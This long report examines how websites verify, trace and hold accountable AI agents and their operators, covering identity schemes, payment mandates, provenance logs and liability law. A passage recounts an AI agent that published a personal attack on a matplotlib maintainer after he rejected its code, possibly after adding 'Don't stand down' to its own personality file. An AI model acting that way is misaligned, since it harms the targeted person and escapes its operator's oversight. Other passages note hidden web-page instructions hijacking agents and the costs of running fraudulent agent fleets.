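Sumsub, a competitor, verifies the person and does little to judge the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Sumsub’s AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity*, its software first detects that a visitor is automated, then estimates the risk, and asks for a liveness check only at critical moments such as opening an account, changing who controls it or making a large payout. Honest customers therefore face fewer liveness checks, but the control over most of an agent's actions depends on an accurate risk score.

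Sumsub claims to be the first company to bind agents to verified people "at scale", but its announcement gives no number of agents and no error rate. The announcement cites a 180% rise in multi-step, coordinated attacks in 2025, a figure from Sumsub's own fraud report. That rise is a reason to want a better check, but it doesn't show that Sumsub's check works.

KYA-OS is a specification that any company can build on. The identity company Vouched wrote it as an extension of the Model Context Protocol and gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. Keisner and Hobbs compare it to a power of attorney in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*. A title company can complete a house sale with a buyer's attorney it has never met, because a notarised document names the buyer, the attorney and what the attorney may do. Under KYA-OS, an agent likewise presents proof of its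 own identity, proof of the user's identity, and a credential from the user that sets out the agent's permissions. A program in front of the website checks all three before letting the request through.

Keisner and Hobbs, who work for Vouched, list four questions a site has about an agent: who it is, who authorised it, what it may do and whether the site can trust it. They write that KYA-OS answers all four, but the three proofs cover only the first three. They acknowledge elsewhere that sites still need their own monitoring and defences against abuse. None of the four questions is about how many agents the user has.

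A company can also adopt only a small part of KYA-OS. The specification has three levels. The first lets a company use the identifiers it already has, the second adds support for revocation, and the third adds audit trails that nobody can alter. A bank told that an agent "supports KYA-OS" should therefore ask which level it supports.

The evidence for KYA-OS so far consists of early demonstrations in which agents bought things for consumers, described in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. Keisner and Hobbs mention one online merchant. A demonstration can show that an honest agent gets through, but not how many dishonest ones would. The foundation's *Trusted AI Agents* page describes a task force that meets weekly and lists a reference implementation among its projects.

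Shufti cites only one outside test, which covers the selfie check. The testing company iBeta certified the check at Level 3 for resistance to "presentation attacks", in which someone holds something like a photograph or a mask up to the camera. The test is useful evidence about the selfie check, but it doesn't cover agent recognition, the trust score or the mandate.

A test of the whole scheme would have to report both how many fraudulent visits it misses and how many honest ones it rejects. Suppose a site gets 100,000 agent visits a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A check that catches 90% of the fraudulent visits and wrongly rejects 2% of the others would stop 900 fraudulent visits and turn away 1,980 from honest customers' agents. Whether a shop would accept that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs it, so a shop learns very little from a vendor's promise to block "rogue agents".

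### Trusted Agent Delegation

A bank can ask its customers to register their agents, but most websites have no such relationship with their visitors. Trusted Agent Delegation is meant for these websites. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, proposed it on 5 November 2026, the day Cloudflare published *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). The post's central rule is that the relationship between users and sites "must be upheld regardless of intermediation" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). This means a shop should be able to recognise a customer, serve her and hold her to account when she sends an agent, just as if she had come herself.

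The proposal has three parts: identity, reputation and accountability. For identity, a site chooses among the four levels according to the risk: "nothing", "session" (one agent instance), "account" (one user over time) or "unique" (one person everywhere). Applied to common tasks, they might work like this:

| Task | Sensible level | What the site gains | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
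| Reading a page | Nothing | It can judge the agent service by its record | How many people are behind the requests |
| Reading thousands of pages | Session | It can stop one agent and leave the service's other users alone | Whether the same user starts again in a new session |
| Opening an account | Account, or unique if each person may have only one | It can take the user's history into account | At the account level, whether she has other identifiers |
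| Moving money | Unique | It can keep out someone it has banned for fraud | Whether she approved this payment |

The last row matters most to a bank, which usually knows its customers already. The levels describe the user and don't cover what the agent may do, so a bank would still need a mandate or token showing that the user approved the transfer.

The sensible level of checking also depends on what an account can do. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) announced in June that any agent could use a temporary account to put a program online on Cloudflare's servers within seconds. This spared agents a sign-up process built for humans. Five months later, the company was asking how sites could hold agents' users responsible. A script can presumably request temporary accounts too, so Cloudflare has to limit the damage by restricting what each account can do.

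#### Reputation

A stable identifier lets a shop build trust in a customer even if her traffic looks automated. The shop can also be wary of users who keep changing identifiers to avoid building a history. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that sites should care about a visitor's intent and behaviour, since there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans".

The price of a new identifier again determines how well these checks work against a fleet. Under the proposal, account identifiers can come from the service that runs the agent. If a shop accepts them only from services that charge $20 a month per account, a spammer pays $200,000 a month for 10,000 of them. If it also accepts them from a free service that allows unlimited accounts, the spammer pays almost nothing. An identifier with no history might belong to an honest customer or to the spammer, so the shop can treat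 it cautiously but can't reject it outright.

#### Acting on abuse reports

When a site reports an abusive user, the company that runs the agent service has to act so that the site doesn't have to block all of the service's users. Biometric Update compares this to how email providers respond to spam reports. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls before it lists a service as verified, and many sites follow its lists.

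This gives a service a reason to act, because its other users could lose access if it ignores one spammer. The threat is weaker against the largest services. A small shop that blocked Muse would turn away millions of possible customers, with little effect on Meta. A service also needs a way to check the reports, or a shop could use them against a customer who had only disputed a charge.

An operator can avoid these checks by running agents on their own machines. According to Rijo, the post is mainly about agents hosted elsewhere and deals separately with local ones, such as OpenClaw. A spammer's local agents can look like people using ordinary browsers, and there is no hosting company to complain to. A site could demand the "unique" level from everyone before a risky action, but that would also burden human visitors.

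Both companies would gain from the proposal. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agent traffic, and World ID is one of the few identifiers that could serve as "unique". Rijo reported that the coalition that is supposed to take the work to the IETF had not named its members by 8 November. Cloudflare has given no dates for most of the proposal, though one related tool is in early access. The tool shows a site whether a personal agent made a login request. It also lets the site use a scrambled form of the user's ID to block one account without blocking the agent for its other users.

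### Binding a purchase to an approval

Payment companies have a narrower problem. When a customer disputes a charge, they need to know whether she approved that purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates to show what a customer has approved. If the customer is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and she approves them by signing on her device. If the agent then swaps a pair of boots for a gift card, the signatures no longer match the basket. If she will be away, she signs her instructions in advance, for example to buy brown boots in her size for up to $150 by Friday. A separate record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

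The signed basket is much better evidence than the signed instructions, because it leaves little to argue about. An agent that buys brown boots for $149 has kept to her instructions, but she may find the boots ugly and want her money back. The signed instructions do at least rule out the gift card. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST, proposes applying the same principle to agents' permissions in general, partly to stop hidden instructions from taking over an agent.

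Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, focuses more on the agent. A service that Visa has approved signs its requests to the shop with the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Each signature is valid for a few minutes, for that shop and page, and shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The agent can also pass on details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. A shop could reasonably use this protocol to check that Visa knows the agent, and AP2's records to check what the customer agreed to.

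A payment card can also act as an identity check, since a bank has normally verified the cardholder. The new version of Visa CLI, Visa's wallet for agents, uses payment credentials to verify agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). The credentials show which account will pay, but any number of agents can use one card.

Most of these checks are still being tested. Visa (2026) announced in November that more than 140 payment companies, merchants and other businesses had joined a programme that already included over 175 card issuers in 45 markets. These figures don't measure sales. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that participants are testing how to recognise, authenticate and process agents' purchases. One participant, the payment company Worldline, had already completed live purchases in several European markets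 that summer.

These checks don't stop a fleet whose operator is willing to pay. Suppose a shop releases 500 pairs of a rare boot and allows one pair per customer. A reseller with 500 agents, 500 cards and 500 delivery addresses can produce 500 valid approvals and buy every pair. Other customers then get none, even though each purchase matches what the cardholder agreed to.

### Bans, conditions and partnerships

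Many companies have set their own rules without waiting for these schemes. United Airlines banned unauthorised AI agents on 11 November. Its terms require written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys on its website or in its app, even if a person supervises it, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. The ban also applies to travel agencies, and under its contract with passengers, United will cancel without notice any booking made by an AI agent. At the time, United had not authorised any outside agent.

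United gave security as its main reason for banning AI agents from booking flights, including the risk that an agent might buy something by mistake or spend the customer's frequent-flyer miles. It also noted that passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt pointed to commercial reasons too, saying that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary and that flight searches cost airlines money, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. A KYA check would address some of the security concerns but none of the commercial ones, so better credentials alone may not persuade United to let agents in.

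Delta allows AI agents under certain conditions. Since October, its terms have made customers responsible for everything done by an agent they authorise and required them to cover any resulting claims against Delta, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms and uses an AI model to summarise them. Delta can still refuse any agent, and an earlier version of the terms banned bots without written permission. In practice, the airline responds to agents that look up fares, its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said in an interview covered by Shaikh in *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*. He said Delta knows who the customer is but not who her agent is, and allows only what it knows the customer wants.

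Other companies are similarly split. Amazon has blocked Muse while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* reports that Southwest lets people search for flights in ChatGPT but has them pay on its own website. Southwest therefore doesn't have to check whether the agent may spend their money. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents, but 95% of the financial companies surveyed by the identity firm Signicat plan to accept applications that authorised agents start for customers. Only 15% of the consumers in the same study would trust AI with their digital identity, according to Biometric Update.

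A ban works only as well as the company can detect agents. Bastian said that Delta can identify them but gave no error rate, and United hasn't explained how it detects them. A customer who reads the terms may book without her AI assistant, but a reseller whose agents imitate people in ordinary browsers has no reason to stop using them. Written rules therefore affect honest users first, though they give the airline grounds to cancel a reseller's bookings once it finds them.

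For now, these companies lose few sales by banning agents. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and agents ordered 500 of the meals and four of the rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. Agents therefore placed about one in 635,000 orders. Cloudflare argues that blocking will stop working once most traffic comes from agents, but it doesn't say when that will happen.

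### Meta's registry

Meta acquired the beginnings of a know-your-agent scheme when it bought Moltbook in March 2026. Axios reported an internal post in which Meta executive Vishal Shah described Moltbook's work as establishing a registry of verified agents tied to human owners.

It was a weak registry of people because it tied agents to X accounts, and one person can hold any number of those. Most of its agents also had no verified owner.

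Meta could check identity better with its own data, because a Facebook account with ten years of friends and photographs is much harder to fake in bulk than a new X account. But Muse, which Meta released six months after buying Moltbook, gives websites no verifiable identity, so shops it visits can't use what Meta knows about the person using it.

### Operators who pass the checks

Linking agents to verified owners lets a site count how many agents each owner has, which it can't do from a signature alone. But someone still has to set a limit, and neither Shufti's announcement nor Sumsub's mentions one. Without a limit, one person could link 10,000 agents to a single genuine passport.

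With a limit of ten agents per owner, a spammer needs 1,000 owners to run 10,000 agents. Suppose a set of forged documents costs $15 and the check catches 90% of forged sets. The spammer then has to submit an average of ten sets for each one that passes, so each owner costs $150 and the fleet costs $150,000. If the check catches only half, the fleet costs $30,000. This difference is another reason for sites to ask vendors for their error rates. KYC checks also establish control of an account, which Sada, of Tools for Humanity, described as the wrong test for agents, according to Biometric Update.

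Hired people are harder to stop because their documents and faces are real. If 1,000 people each accept $20 to register as owners, the fleet costs $20,000. Liveness checks add little to that. If each of the 10,000 agents triggers a one-minute check once a month, the hired people spend about 167 hours a month on selfies, which costs around $830 at $5 an hour. The operator's main difficulty would be keeping all 1,000 people on call.

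Sumsub says it can detect networks of "mules", people who let criminals use their identities or accounts, by looking for suspicious patterns across devices, accounts and sessions. That should work against an operator who runs 1,000 people's agents on one server. Detection gets harder as honest customers adopt hosted agents, because a shared machine is no longer suspicious when millions of Muse users reach a site through the same few cloud networks. Shared payment details would still be a useful sign, since 1,000 supposed strangers whose agents all send money to one bank account are easy to connect, whatever machines they use.

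## Tracing an action to its operator and holding the operator responsible

Registration checks can't stop every dishonest operator, so sites and victims also need a way to trace a harmful action to the person behind it. They can do this only if somebody kept the right records beforehand. They must then show that this person is legally responsible, and the law on that is unsettled for AI agents.

### Records of an agent's actions

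Provenance is a checkable record of where something came from. For an agent's action, the record should include the time, the request, the agent's key, the permission for the action, and the agent's model and configuration at the time. It should also include what the agent had just read. If hidden text on a web page tricked the agent, this record may be the only evidence that points to the text's author rather than the agent's honest owner.

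Whoever runs an agent can normally edit its log. A common protection is to chain the entries together:

1. The software writes an entry and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anybody alters the entry.
2. It includes that fingerprint in the next entry, and so on down the log.
3. Every hour, it signs the latest fingerprint and sends it to an outside party.

If the operator later deletes one of Tuesday's messages, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match the ones the outside party holds. Without the outside party, the operator could recompute the whole chain in seconds. The chain also can't reveal an action that the software never logged. It helps if the shop signs a receipt saying that it received a certain request from a certain key at 14:02, and both sides keep a copy.

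Blackburn and colleagues included records of this kind in their payment protocol. A refund or dispute adds a new linked record without changing the old one. The system also records which version of an organisation's rules it applied, so a reviewer can later reconstruct a decision. Each agent's registration lists a responsible person or role. A role is often better because an agent may still be running after the employee who set it up has left.

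Attestation is evidence that particular software was running. When a machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. An investigator can compare this fingerprint with that of the software the operator claims to have used. However, Ramil and colleagues point out that SPIFFE, the standard many companies use to identify their running programs, attests which program is running but not which model weights. An operator who rents a model through an API couldn't attest to the weights in any case, because they are on the model company's servers.

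An agent's configuration matters at least as much as its model. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an agent's instructions, personality file, tools and credentials can all change while the model stays the same. A useful record would therefore keep every version of those files and show when each change was made and by whom, including any changes the agent made itself.

These records differ from content provenance, which concerns where a text, picture or video came from, though people often confuse the two. C2PA, an industry standard for provenance, attaches a signed history to a file, showing for example that one program generated an image and another cropped it. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content. Both can help a reader recognise AI-generated material, but they seldom identify an operator, because the signature usually belongs to the software's maker and the watermark is normally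 the same for all the software's users. A screenshot also drops the C2PA record, and paraphrasing a text weakens its watermark.

### One message traced back

Suppose a customer of an online shoe shop gets a message on the shop's site, telling her that her boots are stuck at customs and that she must pay $80 through a link. She pays, and the boots arrive the next day with no mention of customs. An investigator would ideally follow four links:

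1. The shop's records show which account sent the message, when, and from what address.
2. The request carries a key that belongs to one agent, and the agent service can look it up.
3. The delegation record shows which customer authorised the agent and what she allowed it to do.
4. An identity check connects that customer to a real person.

| Missing link | What the investigator has left | Cost |
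|---|---|---|
| Account record | The text of the message | The shop can't tell whether the sender contacted one customer or 500 |
| Agent's own key | A key or address that many agents share | The service has to examine all of them, or block them all |
| Delegation record | An agent and the customer who pays for it | Nobody can tell whether she ordered the message, the agent exceeded its instructions, or a thief used its key |
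| Verified owner | An email address and perhaps a payment card | The investigator needs court orders for other companies' records, which may lead to an invented person |

If an investigator needs four records to trace an action to a person, and each can be obtained 80% of the time, independently of the others, the trace succeeds in only 41% of cases. If each can be obtained 95% of the time, the figure is 81%. Delay also lowers the success rate, since a shop that deletes its logs after 30 days can't help a customer who complains on day 35.

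A complete chain can also end at the wrong person. If the spammer paid a man $20 to register as the agent's owner, the chain will lead the investigator to that man. The next step is to find out who paid him, or who received the $80.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent behind the account, MJ Rathbun, then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally. Shambaugh described the attack in a series of posts, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

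Outsiders could not trace Rathbun's account far, because they had GitHub's public record of what it did there but no logs of anything else. Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent running on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the model as unknown.

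The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator said they gave the agent little supervision beyond replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After it reported the negative reaction to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

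The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and Shambaugh thought this was probably true. He gave odds of 75% that the agent had acted without direction, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person had written it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. The proposal, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent wrote posts of around 1,000 words too quickly for a person. The agent also used straight apostrophes, while the operator used curly ones. As evidence for the last possibility, he cited an estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots. That appears to be Li's figure, which was based on irregular timing alone, so it adds little support.

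An ordinary log of the operator's messages would have settled most of this. Instead, the evidence is a statement from an unknown person. One clause reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

The agent's personality file included "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", but no instruction to be malicious. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added, so the agent may have written that line. A saved history of the file would show whether the operator set up a combative agent or neglected one that became combative.

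Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut down the agent, and its GitHub account became inactive. He never learned the operator's name, so he had no one to sue.

### Who could be responsible

Depending on how an agent is set up, a victim might pursue up to five parties:

| Party | Why it might be responsible | Why it might not be |
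|---|---|---|
| The person who configured the agent | Chose its instructions and could switch it off | Didn't foresee or approve the action |
| The company deploying it | Profits from the work and assigns the tasks | Followed its supplier's advice |
| The agent service | Hosts the agent, keeps its logs and can cancel its keys | Serves millions of people and didn't choose the task |
| The model developer | Trained the behaviour that caused the harm | Had no control over the instructions or tools |
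| The platform | Displays the result and can remove it | Didn't write it |

One person configured and deployed the Rathbun agent, and no agent service hosted it. Suing the platform is rarely promising in the United States, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post.

#### Negligence

Victims usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. They have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

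Suppose an operator's fleet of agents answers questions about home repairs, and one answer in 100,000 causes $20,000 of damage to a house. The expected damage is 20 cents per answer. Having a person check each answer costs 50 cents, so the formula doesn't require it. A filter that costs one cent per answer and catches half of the dangerous answers prevents ten cents of damage, so an operator who leaves it out is negligent.

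Courts seldom have such exact numbers. In Rathbun's case, though, the precaution of reading one blog post before it went out would have taken a few minutes. An operator who tells an agent not to back down, and then to reply without asking, has a weak claim to have been careful.

#### The law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. A principal is normally bound by what the agent does within the authority given, and an employer is usually liable for harm that employees cause at work. These rules assume two legal persons, so they don't fit software neatly, because an AI agent isn't a legal person. A court can often reach the same result by treating the AI agent as its operator's tool.

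US law is clearer on contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A customer whose AI assistant orders boots will therefore find it hard to avoid paying by arguing that software placed the order.

#### Terms of service

Terms of service can make a person responsible without any argument about duty of care, but only if that person agreed to them. GitHub's terms have long allowed automated accounts if a person accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what the account does, and they limit each person to one free automated account. These terms give GitHub grounds to suspend an account, but they don't give it the operator's name, and a victim such as Shambaugh isn't a party to them.

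### Should operators pay even if they were careful?

Strict liability would make an operator pay for harm regardless of fault. The repair fleet shows why this might be worth having. If each answer earns four cents from advertising, the fleet earns $4,000 a day and spends $1,000 on the filter. Even with the filter, the expected damage is $10,000 a day, but a careful operator owes none of it under negligence and keeps $3,000. Under strict liability the fleet would lose $7,000 a day, so the operator would shut it down or improve it. In negligence cases, courts consider how carefully someone acts but seldom whether they should be doing so much of it, which is a particular problem when a script can multiply the activity.

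Strict liability would also spare victims from proving what happened inside an agent whose logs only the operator has.

There are good reasons not to hold operators strictly liable. The operator may be unable to prevent the harm, for example if a model provider changes the model overnight or a web page contains hidden instructions. A retired teacher with one assistant can't insure against that as easily as a company can. If operators always pay, model developers also have less reason to fix faults that only they can fix. In the United States, strict liability wouldn't help with cases like Shambaugh's, because since 1974 the Supreme Court has generally required some fault before anyone is liable for defamation on matters of public concern.

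The most serious problem with strict liability is that it works only on operators whom victims can find. If victims can trace one harm in ten, the repair fleet's expected bill falls from $10,000 a day to $1,000, and the fleet is profitable again. A stricter rule also gives operators more reason to hide, so it could burden registered firms while spammers keep operating as before.

Strict liability makes the most sense for operators of large commercial fleets, who can buy insurance and have a reason to identify themselves because they want access to shops and banks. For people with one or two agents, negligence seems fairer. Courts could strengthen the negligence standard by presuming that an operator who kept no logs was careless.

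### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on responsibility for agents began partly as a dispute over identification. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests with a name that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

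Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

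The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August. It held that the customer, using her own computer, was the one who accessed Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

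The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents, left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Shumaker observed that the outcome depended on how the user's browser, Perplexity's servers and Amazon's servers interacted. The reasoning may not apply to agents like Muse and Dots, which can run on a company's computers instead of the customer's.

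In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compared the case with Ticketmaster v. RMG (2007), which is closer to a dispute about fleets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to make blocking harder. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. A court could likewise hold an agent service responsible for helping its customers pose as many separate visitors.

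The Software & Information Industry Association argued that the Ninth Circuit had left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for it, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The association used "operator" to mean Perplexity, but the court's reasoning suggests that the operator is the customer. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

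Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Amazon objected, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' logins. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

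Contract law may suit Amazon's purpose, but the contract is with the customer. If her agent breaks the terms, she is in breach, though she may never have read them. Goldman worried that people could face serious legal risks simply by not researching each site's rules.

At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim would presumably avoid the Ninth Circuit's objection, since employees act for the company. By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final ruling on who is responsible for the assistant's shopping.

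### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. General law still applies to them, along with a few newer rules:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to operators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Some must disclose AI-generated content |
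| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Adopted, but most start on 2 December 2027 | Human oversight and log-keeping for listed uses |
| EU directive on defective products | Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 | Strict liability, but for manufacturers, with software included |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposal withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault easier to prove |
| California's AB 316 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | No defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
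| US standards initiative for AI agents | Voluntary work, begun in February 2026 | None directly |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance, published in January 2026 | Recommends that named people stay accountable |

Article 50 mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, not whose AI it is. Companies that supply AI systems must design them so that people know when they are interacting with one. Slovenia's regulator AKOS confirms that this covers agents. Organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls "deployers", must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

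The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist with an agent like Rathbun might therefore have no duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads Article 50, but they aren't binding.

The duties for high-risk systems would help an investigator most, because deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that an amendment in July moved these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Even after that date, they would not normally apply to an agent that posts reviews or proposes code, because they cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

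California's AB 316 is more directly useful because it bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. The operator of an agent like Rathbun could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it. Otsuka and colleagues list no federal law on AI identity, only standards work and rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.

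Singapore's framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. A court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful operator does, but ignoring it isn't an offence in itself.

### Stopping an agent

Victims usually want the harm to stop before anyone decides who must compensate them. The platform can suspend the account, the agent service can cancel the agent's key, and the person who delegated authority can withdraw it. A model provider or server host can also cut the agent off. Each measure works only if that party is involved. Blocking Rathbun at one model provider would have done little, because its operator was already using several.

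An abuse report should contain the account name, the time, a link to the content and any signature that came with the request. If the service can tell which other agents belong to the same operator, it should check them too. If a fleet makes 100,000 posts a day, a service that takes two days to respond lets it make 200,000 more posts. Trusted Agent Delegation would give services a reason to respond faster, since a slow one could lose its verified status.

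Removing evidence of an agent's actions too early can protect its operator. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record of what it had done. A platform can usually limit the harm and keep the evidence by hiding the harmful content and preserving a copy with its logs.

An abandoned agent needs another remedy because nobody reads the warnings sent to its owner. Its credentials should expire unless a person renews them, and the service should suspend it if its owner doesn't answer messages. The law could also treat it like an abandoned car, for which the registered keeper remains responsible. None of this would have stopped Rathbun sooner, since its operator was still sending it short replies.

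### Whom the public blames

The fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 American adults in October 2026 and asked who should be responsible if an agent completes a fraudulent transaction. More than half didn't choose anyone. Among the 885 who gave an opinion, 65% chose the company behind the agent, 14% chose themselves, 11% chose the merchant and 10% chose their bank or card provider, according to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*. Those who chose the company behind the agent were therefore about 28% of everyone surveyed.

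SEON sells products that help businesses detect risky agents, so it benefits from public worry about them. Other polls had similar results. Riskified, another fraud-prevention company, found in early 2026 that 50.8% of consumers thought AI platforms should be responsible for unauthorised purchases, according to MarTech Series. Forrester's *When Things Go Wrong With A Commerce Task* reports that more than two in five respondents would blame the AI service when a shopping task goes wrong.

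These answers fit poorly with the Ninth Circuit's view that the customer is the one who accesses the shop, though the court was interpreting a hacking law, not deciding who bears losses from fraud. The poll questions were also about consumers whose own agents failed them, and people might answer differently about a spammer who runs 10,000 agents.

### Does traceability endanger anonymous speech?

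People have good reasons to speak anonymously. An employee may want to report a dangerous factory, or a teenager may want advice that her parents would forbid. If every agent's post can be traced to a verified owner, people who use agents to write or publish lose their anonymity. The US Supreme Court recognised a right to anonymous political speech in 1995, when it struck down an Ohio ban on unsigned campaign leaflets.

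South Korea's experience supports the objection. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of commenters. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users from two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year.

Escrowed identity is a possible compromise. The operator stays anonymous to the site and the public, while someone else keeps the name under lock:

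1. An identity company checks who the operator is and encrypts the name.
2. It splits the decryption key among three independent holders, so that any two of them can recover the name but none can do it alone.
3. The site receives a pseudonym and proof that a name is in escrow.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the site's records to a court. If the court approves, two holders recover that one name.

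Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of leaking or misusing its part over ten years. With a single holder, the chance that the names are leaked or misused is also 5%. If it takes two of three holders to reveal the names, the chance falls to about 0.7%, provided the holders fail independently. They may not, since one government could pressure all three. Placing them in different countries would make this harder, but would also slow legitimate investigations.

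The test a court uses to decide whether to unmask an operator matters as much as the cryptography. American courts have a test for unmasking anonymous writers, which comes from Dendrite v. Doe, a 2001 New Jersey case. The person suing must try to notify the writer, identify the exact statements and produce enough evidence to support the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the writer's right to anonymity. Under this test, an operator accused of defamation would get a chance to object before anyone learned their name.

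Escrow still gives up the untraceability that a personhood credential is meant to guarantee. It also doesn't stop a spammer who registers with a hired person's passport. Sites could reasonably reserve it for agents that move money or for operators who want to run hundreds of accounts, and let a person with one agent post an opinion without it. If the only danger is too much traffic, anonymous tokens can limit it without anyone storing operators' names.
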